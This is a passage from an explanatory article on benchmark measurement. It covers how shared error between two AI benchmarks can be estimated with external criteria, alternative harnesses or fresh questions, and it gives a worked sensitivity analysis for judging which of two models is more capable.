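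The study had many conversations but only four Llama models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Any two measures that improve with size will correlate across such a group. With four models, even a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to nearly 1. Schaeffer and colleagues also found three dimensions in the correlations between benchmarks and human judgments, but three is the most that four models can produce. They caution that the small sample may limit how far their predictions apply to other models.

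One external criterion can't determine the shared error of A and B, for the same reason that a third benchmark couldn't. Two criteria can, if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the benchmarks. Suppose the number of customer requests resolved, Y, rises by 2 for each point of capability, and a manager's rating, Z, rises by 0.5. With a signal variance of 65,

Cov(A, Y) × Cov(A, Z)/Cov(Y, Z) = 130 × 32.5/65 = 65

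As with the two clean benchmarks in the four-benchmark test, this gives the correct signal variance.

External criteria can share errors with benchmarks and with each other. If people prefer long, confident answers, and a language model that grades a benchmark does too, wordy models will do well on both. Raters can also be influenced by earlier ratings. In one study of psychology trainees that Campbell and Fiske used, staff had seen the trainees' ratings of themselves and of one another before rating the trainees. Campbell and Fiske therefore relied mainly on the self-ratings and teammates' ratings, which were made independently. Managers who know which model leads a benchmark could be influenced by its reputation in the same way, so they should judge the work without knowing which model produced it.

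### Choosing a design

The last column of this table shows roughly how many independent models are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shared error covariance of 15. The figure for external criteria assumes they are about as noisy as the extra benchmarks in the four-benchmark test.

| Design | Shared error it removes | Shared error it leaves | Main cost | Minimum tests | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
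| Two abilities by two methods | Effects of one method | Effects common to both methods | Building each test in two forms | Four | 35 |
| Two harnesses or graders | Effects of one harness or grader | Leaks and narrow skills that both tests reward | Running or grading everything twice | Two, each in both setups | 21 |
| Fresh questions | Leaks of old questions | Harness, grader and training for the question style | Writing new questions each round | Two public and two fresh | 50 |
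| External criteria | Errors confined to benchmarks | Errors that also affect the outcomes | Human time and real work | Two benchmarks and two outcomes | Over 200 |

Running existing benchmarks in a second harness is usually the best design to start with, because it needs no new questions and fewer models than the other designs. But even this is difficult with frontier models, because a dozen independent models could reliably reveal an error covariance only if it were about 30 or larger, which is twice the variance in capability that the running example assumes at the frontier.

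The computing required can also be substantial. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips to test 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They have released the models' individual answers, so the developer of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and compare the results without rerunning the original 56.

### With only two published scores

An analyst who can't run any tests can still report how much the conclusion depends on shared error:

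1. Decide which abilities should count as capability. Someone choosing a coding assistant shouldn't treat coding skill as noise.
2. Find out who ran each benchmark, and with what harness, grader, effort setting and questions. Anything the two scores have in common is a possible source of shared error.
3. Collect scores on both benchmarks for as many other models as possible, choosing them by release date and not by score. Calculate the two variances and the covariance. If there are no other models, report the two scores separately, because there is no way to estimate the right weights.
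4. Check whether the gap between the model's two scores is unusual for those benchmarks. If it is, look for a cause before combining them.
5. Choose several plausible values of the error covariance c, including zero. For each one, use Cov(A, B) − c as the signal variance and recalculate the estimate.

The table applies the last step to the model that scored 12 points above average on A and 4 above on B, and compares it with another model that scored 4 on A and 12 on B.

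| Assumed c | Signal variance | Estimated capability (95% interval) | Chance that it is more capable than the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 90 | 9.0 (5.5 to 12.5) | 84% |
| 0 | 80 | 8.0 (1.4 to 14.6) | 68% |
| 15 | 65 | 6.5 (−2.2 to 15.2) | 62% |
| 30 | 50 | 5.0 (−4.4 to 14.4) | 58% |

The analyst should also report the value of c at which the conclusion changes. This model has at least a 95% chance of being better than average as long as c is no more than about 10.6. If A and B use the same harness and grader, the analyst has little basis for ruling out a larger c.

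Shared error alone never puts the rival ahead in this example, but unequal loadings can. If c is zero and B's loading is 1.25 times A's, the rival leads by 7.1 to 4.8. The analyst should therefore repeat the calculation across the plausible range of loadings and not name a winner if the order changes.
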